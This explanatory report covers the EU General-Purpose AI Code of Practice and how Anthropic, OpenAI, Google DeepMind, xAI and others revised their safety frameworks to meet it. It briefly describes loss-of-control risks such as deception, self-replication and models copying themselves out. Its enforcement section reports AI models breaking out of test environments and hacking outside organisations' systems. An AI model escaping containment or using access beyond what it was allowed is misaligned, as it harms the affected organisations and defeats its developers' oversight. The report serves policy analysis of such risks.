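# How AI developers changed their safety frameworks to meet the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

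## What does the EU Code of Practice require of a developer's safety framework?

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which severe harms its models could cause, how it tests for them, and which safeguards it will have in place before it builds or releases more capable models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. No law required the companies to write these documents, so they could change them at will.

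Two EU texts now bear on developers' safety frameworks. The AI Act is a binding law, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document, drafted by independent experts and published by the EU on 10 July 2025, to help developers comply with the Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, Safety and Security (from here on "the Code"), is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

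### What the AI Act demands, and what signing adds

The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These models can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots, coding tools and AI agents. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

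Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

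Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists four duties for providers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. When a model falls into this class, its provider must also notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, without delay, EUbusiness reported.

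That leaves open how much testing is enough and who decides that the remaining risk is small enough. A company could answer both questions in good faith and still not know whether the AI Office would agree. The Code supplies the missing detail and gives developers that sign it some certainty. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission states in its answers on signing that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

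However, the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company that signs can still be found in breach. A company may also withdraw at any time, and when the Commission updates the text, it will invite each signatory to sign again.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Sorbonne Université, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, and the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover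 or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

### The ten commitments

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments, each with numbered measures. The first requires a safety framework, on which the other nine depend.

Under Commitment 1 a signatory must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk and by what rules it judges that risk acceptable. The description may be high-level, but some contents are compulsory:

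- the trigger points, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development, at which the company runs lighter tests on a model;
- the criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers (described levels of model capability at which stated safeguards become necessary) and the safeguards that go with each tier;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
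- whether and how outside parties, governments included, influence the decision to proceed with a model;
- who in the company answers for which part of the work, and how the company updates the Framework.

The third item requires a developer to state in writing when it expects its models to become more dangerous than they are today, along with its assumptions and uncertainties.

Signatories must also keep the Framework current. They must assess it at least once every twelve months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have grounds to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must include any instances in which the company departed from the Framework and the reasons. Every update must have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

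Commitment 2 concerns the identification of risks. For each model the signatory compiles its own list of candidates under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole) and works out which of them qualify as systemic. The examples it must draw on range from major accidents to the concentration of power and even non-human welfare. Whatever that exercise turns up, every signatory must also assess four named risks:

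1. CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps to bring about attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example because it makes them much easier for a malicious person to obtain.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
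3. Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
4. Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside these four, Help Net Security reported. In the Code, fundamental rights are one of the five general headings, so a signatory must consider them but has more freedom over what it does next.

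Under Commitment 3, the company analyzes each risk by gathering background information, evaluating the model, working out how a capability could lead to harm, estimating the probability and severity of that harm, and continuing to monitor after release. The evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary ranks above best practice. The company may express its estimates as a probability distribution or as a word on a qualitative scale, such as "moderate". Outside evaluators also have a role at this stage, subject to conditions on their independence and access.

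Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are not suitable. The company then judges each risk and the overall risk, leaving a safety margin in case tests missed something, capabilities improve after testing, or people find ways around the safeguards. If any of these risks is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. That can mean withholding the model, restricting it, or recalling it if it is already on the market.

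The Code sets no test score or probability of catastrophe at which a risk becomes unacceptable, a large gap that the drafters left on purpose or at least knowingly. Each company writes its own criteria and has to justify them, so two signatories could both comply with frameworks of very different strictness. The AI Office reads each justification and can challenge it if a company sets its tiers high for its own convenience.

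Commitments 5 and 6 cover safeguards. Safety measures must hold up against people who try to defeat them. Examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. For security, the company must define a goal that specifies which attackers it defends against, including at least insiders and a standard outside attacker. The glossary defines the outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with serious attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

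Commitment 7 introduces the other central document. The Framework covers the company's general method, whereas a Model Report tells the AI Office about the risks and safeguards of one model (or sometimes several closely related ones). The company must submit:

- a description of the model, how it came about and how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything;
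- a detailed justification for the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself;
- a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards;
- a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

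Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, monitoring how the owners handle them, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The Code includes an example structure that counts as compliance if a company adopts it in full and it suits the risks. In that structure, a board committee or independent body oversees risk management, and the executive in charge of monitoring risk may not also run research or product development. Commitment 9 requires signatories to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office within days. Commitment 10 requires them to keep detailed records for at least ten years after a model's release, and to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary".

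### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

How much an outsider can learn turns on those last few words.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the signatory must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of the company's internal approval. That approval must come within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | A summary, if and insofar as it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
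| Framework update | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | A summary, on the same condition |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report in hand | A summary, on the same condition, with high-level descriptions of the risk results and safeguards |
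| Model Report update | Within five business days of approval; for a company's most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | Within days of the company learning that its model was involved | Nothing |
| Detailed records of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Nothing |

If a company notifies the Commission on 1 March of its first model with systemic risk and plans to release it on 1 June, it must approve its Framework by 29 March and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approval. The Model Report is due on 1 June, or about three weeks later if the company has already sent an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The company can redact parts of that report only on the basis of national security law. The AI Office will then have both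 documents, but the public might not have a summary of either.

The duty to publish is weak in several ways. It is conditional, and the company is the first to judge whether the condition holds. Measure 10.2, which contains the duty, sets no deadline. The company may leave out of the summary anything that would undermine the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. It also need not publish a summary of its Model Report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. A new model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Everything the AI Office receives falls under the Act's confidentiality rules.

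Developers' frameworks are hard to compare using only the published versions. If a published framework omits a risk, the version held by the AI Office may still cover it. A company can also publish far more than the minimum, so a full public framework is little evidence of what the Code required it to disclose.

The AI Office sees much more, but it also starts from what developers write. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter in which the Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. These groups are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but the text of the Code supports them on this point, since the company writes the criteria, runs the assessment and drafts the report. Outside evaluators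 provide an independent check where the company uses them, and the Commission has the power to test a model itself.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code of Practice. Six of them matter most for frontier models or their distribution: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter is optional for companies that have no model with systemic risk, which probably includes most of these fifteen. The Commission's April list had 28 names, and the eight that no longer appeared by September were all minor companies.

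xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but on severe risks it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, appears on the list. The Act binds all three for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market.

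### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers took effect around the time that two developers disclosed hacks by their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

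A regulation on how the Commission conducts model evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August, days after the Commission gained its new powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests on 26 August, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The safety questions closely follow the Code. They cover how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission sent a separate set of questions, on copyright, to more than 30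 companies.

Sources give different dates for the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv had reported the requests three days earlier.

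Mätzler also notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Companies must still answer them, because the European Commission's *Article 91*, which covers requests about general-purpose models, states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Simple requests about AI systems fall under a different provision of the Act and create no duty to reply, as Mondaq explains. A company risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If it does not answer, Euractiv reported, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering.

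On 1 September the Commission said that more than thirty companies had received requests, but it would not name them (Boursorama, *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them (*KI-Angriffe*).

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) gives 24 November as the date the replies arrived, but no other outlet seems to have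 given that date.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. This would be its furthest step so far, but the Commission has not confirmed it. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had fined neither company.

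Any such case would be legally difficult because the incidents happened during internal testing, and the AI Act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during that research. The Code supports this view, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise in its opening recitals that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend what the Act covers.

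## What did the developers' frameworks lack when the Code was published?

Determining whether a developer tightened its framework after the Code was published on 10 July 2025 requires comparing later versions with the one it already had. Three of the largest signatories had public frameworks by then. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was at version 2.0, dated 4 February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was at version 2, dated 15 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was at version 2.2, in effect from 14 May.

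xAI had only a draft. In February xAI (2025) published it for "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an updated version within three months. The company missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the findings of a watchdog group, the Midas Project. The version that xAI (2025) published without the word "draft" is dated 20 August, six weeks after the Code.

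Three groups have compared company frameworks with the Code, though none of them compared all four of these texts with the final version.

### What the companies had already written

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents for each measure in the Code's safety section. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These were mainly safety frameworks and model cards (documents that each describe a single model). For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

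Most of the Code's measures had some counterpart in what several companies had already published.

That is weaker support than it sounds, because a measure can meet this standard when only five of more than a dozen companies have written anything about it. The researchers also worked from the Code's third draft, which had sixteen safety and security commitments where the final text has ten, and their count doesn't carry over measure by measure. They did not set out to judge legal compliance, and a passage can be relevant to a measure but fall far short of it. For example, a company that reserves the option of hiring outside testers has written about outside testing but has not committed to it.

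A quote from a framework also doesn't show that the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The frameworks also had little track record. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and more than half of the announcements came that year.

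### Risks the frameworks left out

The other two comparisons are more useful for finding gaps. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight companies' frameworks with the Code's measures. Three of the companies, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had no public framework.

The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. METR is a non-profit that proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it is hardly neutral about their worth, but most of its comparison consists of quotations from the companies with the Code's text printed below. METR does not count Mistral, which signed the Code, among the companies that have published a framework.

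Both comparisons use xAI's August text and Google's version 3.0 of September 2025, so they make those two companies' frameworks look better than they were in July.

Harmful manipulation was the clearest gap among the four risks that every signatory must assess. In July, no signatory among the twelve companies on METR's list covered it. METR lists the risk for only two of the companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Google added it on 22 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), and NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code.

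OpenAI and Anthropic had considered the risk of AI persuasion and deliberately left it out of their frameworks. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in an earlier edition but wrote that it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. Its framework covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dealt with political manipulation through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was consulting experts but did not yet understand highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them.

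The frameworks did address the other three risks, but incompletely. OpenAI had capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but none for nuclear and radiological ones. It kept those as research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon but none for cyberattacks, which it had listed as a capability that needed more investigation. The Code requires measurable tiers for both the weapons risk and the cyberattack risk.

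Loss of control is harder to score because each company divided it differently. Google DeepMind had an exploratory section on models that purposely undermine human control, with two capability levels but no safeguard yet for the higher one. OpenAI set thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research, but it was still only studying whether models could replicate themselves or sabotage their safeguards. Anthropic also had thresholds for automated AI research. If a model reached them, Anthropic would have to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue misaligned goals. All three companies had covered part of the risk. It is arguable whether any had covered enough for the Code, though Google DeepMind's two levels probably came closest.

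### How the companies judged a risk

The Code requires companies to write out scenarios for each risk and model how the harm could come about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described such modelling in general terms, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of their frameworks included specific methods, a list of scenarios or the complete risk models. xAI modelled threats only for biological and chemical weapons, by naming five critical steps at which its models should withhold help. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, did better than any of them by publishing its scenarios. In one, a small cell of people with low or moderate skills succeeds at complex chemical and biological work.

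The companies were also vague about looking for risks they had not thought of. The Code says testing should include an open-ended part to find unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's policy specified no steps before release for identifying new kinds of risk, although the company ran adversarial tests and paid outsiders who found flaws. xAI had no designated process for identifying new risks either.

Perhaps the weakest part was the rule for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI would release a highly capable model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic aimed for "acceptable levels" and Google for "an appropriate level". An outsider couldn't tell from these phrases when a company would decide not to go ahead. In the March edition of its comparison, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. The Code doesn't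 define one either, but it requires each company to justify the level it chooses.

xAI's August text was looser still. The company argued that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies, and the Future of Life Institute found no explicit account of how it reaches its decisions.

METR found further gaps. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI were not among the eight, though both have signed the Code, whose rule on unacceptable risks covers development as well as release. Only seven companies planned to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, for instance by giving it tools or training it not to refuse. Without that step, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. xAI was not among those seven, nor among the nine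 companies that stated when or how often they test.

The Code requires companies to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. Neither OpenAI nor Google gave such an estimate. OpenAI wrote only that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

Google had also qualified its whole framework by saying that it might follow the protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. This condition makes sense if one careless competitor can undo everyone else's precautions, but it allowed Google to abandon the protocols without breaking its word.

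The Future of Life Institute found few details about safeguards that an outsider could check. OpenAI offered illustrative examples. Anthropic described the outcomes it wanted but gave no measurable steps for achieving them, and Google declined to list concrete security measures because it expected them to change substantially. xAI named safeguards but did not link them to its thresholds.

### Outside evaluators and the authorities

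All twelve companies on METR's list have what it calls an accountability element. The category is generous, since METR counts intentions and groups boards, staff reporting channels and outside reviewers together. The companies' wording on outside evaluation committed them to little.

OpenAI would work with third parties only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Google wrote that it "may use" external evaluators if it needed their expertise. Anthropic went further. It would seek input from outside experts when it developed and carried out its assessments, and about once a year it would commission a third party to review whether it had followed its main procedures. However, that review would not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions about safety were right, and seeking experts' input did not commit Anthropic to letting them test the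 model independently.

Developers sometimes did more than their frameworks promised. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had third parties extensively test GPT-5's safeguards, although its framework left that choice to the company. A later commitment to outside evaluation may therefore make an existing practice mandatory without adding any new tests.

Oversight inside the companies also varied. Internal or external auditors can provide the assurance that the Code requires. OpenAI did provide for independent audits, but those were of its security controls. The institute found no mention of an audit function in xAI's framework and no body to oversee its risk management. Google's framework did not mention internal reporting channels or protection against retaliation for staff who raise concerns.

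There was almost nothing to compare on reporting serious incidents to the authorities. None of METR's nine common elements concerns it, and the institute's table on governance has no row for it. By contrast, METR (2025) drew up a sample framework in August 2025, using the Code as a source, that has separate headings for serious incidents and independent external assessors.

Some companies promised to tell a government about a dangerous capability. Anthropic would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, its baseline set of safeguards. Google aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when its tests showed an unacceptable risk. Z.ai had no public framework, but it had a written policy of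 telling its regulator.

These notices cannot replace incident reports. A company sends one because of what its model can do, possibly long before anyone is hurt. It could fully keep a promise to send them without ever telling a regulator that someone had used its model in an attack.

### The position on 10 July 2025

Because xAI had no finished framework in July, its row also gives the content of the August text.

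| Developer and text | Manipulation covered? | Outside evaluation promised? | Incident reporting to authorities promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2 | No. OpenAI judged that it did not meet the criteria | Only if OpenAI decided that deeper testing was warranted, and if it was available and feasible | No |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 2.2 | No. Anthropic judged that it did not understand the risk well enough | In part: input from experts and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | No, only notice to the US government of a model that needs stronger safeguards |
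| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* version 2.0 | No | No. Google "may use" external evaluators | No, only an aim to share information about an unmitigated critical capability |
| xAI, February draft for future models | No commitment in force. In August, not among the risks that METR lists for xAI | No commitment in force. In August, an intention to release some information for third-party review | No commitment in force. In August, xAI "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat |

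## Which documents did the signatories write or rewrite to meet the Code?

Between July 2025, when the EU published the Code, and August 2026, when the Commission could begin to enforce it, five of the largest signatories wrote a new safety document or revised an old one. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary policies and each added a separate compliance document to meet legal requirements. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft each revised their single framework. Amazon has apparently published no revision, and Mistral appears to have published no framework.

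California also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. This requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers may therefore have written a document from this period to comply with the Californian law, the EU's rules or both, and they have not always said which.

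OpenAI and xAI were the most explicit about the EU. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. The text that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June cites the Code's safety chapter in its footnotes, whereas six months earlier xAI (2025) had named only the Californian law. Anthropic introduced its compliance document in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, names the EU AI Act alongside two American state laws.

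| Date | Document | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | First finished version, after the draft of February |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 | Revision of a single framework |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, *Frontier Compliance Framework* | New compliance document beside the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | Revision under a new title, for SB 53 |
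| February 2026 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 | Rewrite of the voluntary policy |
| February 2026 | Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Revision of the version of February 2025 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | Revision of a single framework |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI (2026), *Frontier Governance Framework* | New compliance document beside the Preparedness Framework |
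| 30 June 2026 | xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | Revision that cites the Code |

At the end of July 2026, version 3.1 was still the latest framework on Google DeepMind's list, and Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned nothing newer on their pages. Newer versions may exist, since the hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer were arguably grounds for the reassessment the Code requires.

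### METR's example of a Framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a worked example for a hypothetical developer, which companies could consult to see what the Code expected of their own Frameworks. METR based the first version on the third draft of the Code, updated it on 13 August 2025 to match the final text, and added SB 53 as a further source on 18 November.

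The November version has a key that sorts its sentences by origin:

- sentences that METR derived from the Code's list of compulsory contents or from the AI Act itself;
- sentences derived from a more general requirement in the same measure, that the Framework describe at a high level how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk;
- sentences derived from SB 53;
- everything else, including example methods and best practices.

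The second group depends on METR's interpretation of the general requirement, which is that a Framework must describe how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model. METR puts the processes for Commitments 7 to 10, such as writing Model Reports and reporting serious incidents, in the last group. On this reading, a company can leave incident reporting out of its Framework and still comply with the Code, as long as it reports incidents. The AI Office might interpret the requirement differently, but METR's interpretation is a good reason not to treat every omission from a framework as a breach.

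METR wrote in November that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's account, a developer that copied the example and filled in the blanks would not meet that requirement.

The August version contains sample risk tiers, which METR stresses the Code does not prescribe. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For harmful manipulation, the tier is left blank, with a bracketed instruction to define a measurable one. OpenAI also published no tiers for that risk when it wrote its own document nine months later.

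The November version has new sections on a changelog and on risk reports for models that a company uses only internally. It is also more specific about when the imaginary developer assesses risk. The developer starts when it begins to train a model, and runs lighter tests every time effective compute doubles, after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it.

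METR released the example into the public domain, so companies could copy it without crediting METR. OpenAI credits METR in its *Frontier Governance Framework* with first proposing responsible scaling policies, but not with the example.

### Two companies that added a document

When Anthropic explained its decision to sign the Code, it argued that the best policies can adapt with the technology, and noted that it had refined its Responsible Scaling Policy several times in nearly two years. A company that wants to keep refining its policy has a reason not to turn the policy itself into a legal document.

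In December 2025, Anthropic chose to have a separate compliance document for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", the *Frontier Compliance Framework*, and to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The new framework describes how Anthropic assesses severe risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents, as well as its safeguards and the tiers it uses to evaluate its models. Anthropic described much of this as an evolution of what it had already been doing. It wrote that the voluntary policy would reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

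The "other regulatory requirements" presumably include the EU's, since Anthropic had signed the Code months earlier. But Anthropic does not mention the EU or the Code in the announcement, or identify the document as the Framework it must give the AI Office.

Anthropic's transparency page, last updated on 23 July 2026, provides better evidence. It includes harmful manipulation among the risks that the *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers, which the December announcement did not. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four named risks but is not part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so its inclusion suggests that the document is also meant to meet the EU's rules. Either Anthropic revised the framework in the first half of 2026, or it left this risk out of the announcement.

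Two months after publishing its compliance document, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Earlier versions set out the safeguards each capability level would require, and the new version changed how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

Anthropic had argued for SB 53 by saying that it ensures developers can't quietly abandon their safety commitments as models become more capable or competition grows. That protection presumably covers only what a company puts in its compliance document, so a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is as easy to withdraw as it was before either law.

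OpenAI took the same approach but explained the legal position much more fully. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about nine weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The document has two legal functions:

1. Under SB 53 it is the framework that the law requires OpenAI to publish.
2. Under the Code it is the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework.

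The same twenty-page document is the complete version in California and a summary in the EU, where the AI Office should have a fuller version.

OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. It says the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations. In that document, it adds that the two texts together describe its practices and may define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework also does not depend on the computing power thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

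Neither the *Frontier Governance Framework* nor OpenAI's announcement includes a rule for conflicts between the framework and the older document. This matters in practice because the framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had deliberately left out of the older document.

OpenAI has probably not changed its Preparedness Framework since before the Code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published on 31 July, describes the framework as in place since 2023 and updated in 2025, which is consistent with the release of version 2 in April 2025. If the framework has not changed since then, everything OpenAI has published in response to the Code's requirements for a Framework is in the compliance document.

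Several of its procedures follow the Code closely. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every twelve months, and if it finds that it has departed from the Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. It will consider every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It lists three cases in which it need not do so:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
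- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer, for which OpenAI cites the relevant appendix of the Code.

METR's example has nearly the same three exceptions, because METR also took them from the Code.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and decides which are necessary, although the heads of several safety teams can propose them. Material changes go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days, a deadline that the Code does not impose. For more on how it decides whether to release a model, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

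### Three companies that revised the framework they had

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* about ten weeks after the Code and version 3.1 the following April. Version 3.1 got little attention, partly because Google issued no press release for it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the changes Google made. Google added a lower class of capability thresholds so that it would start managing some risks before they became severe. It raised the level of security it recommends for models that people could misuse for serious harm. It also merged two of its risk categories and added a glossary and a section on governance.

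The change most relevant to the Code is the structure of version 3.1, which sets out five steps: identify the risk, assess it before safeguards, apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. Commitments 2 to 5 of the Code follow a similar sequence. The GovAI commentary says the new layout makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. Version 3.1 also uses "Google", the name on the list of signatories, where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind".

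Google apparently has no separate public document for SB 53 or the EU. The GovAI commentary compared Google with Anthropic and OpenAI on this point and found no sign of one, though there could be a longer text that only the AI Office has seen. According to the commentary, Google says only that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems in the Framework's new governance section. It doesn't name who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Either Google has given the AI Office more detail, or its Framework lacks detail on a compulsory item.

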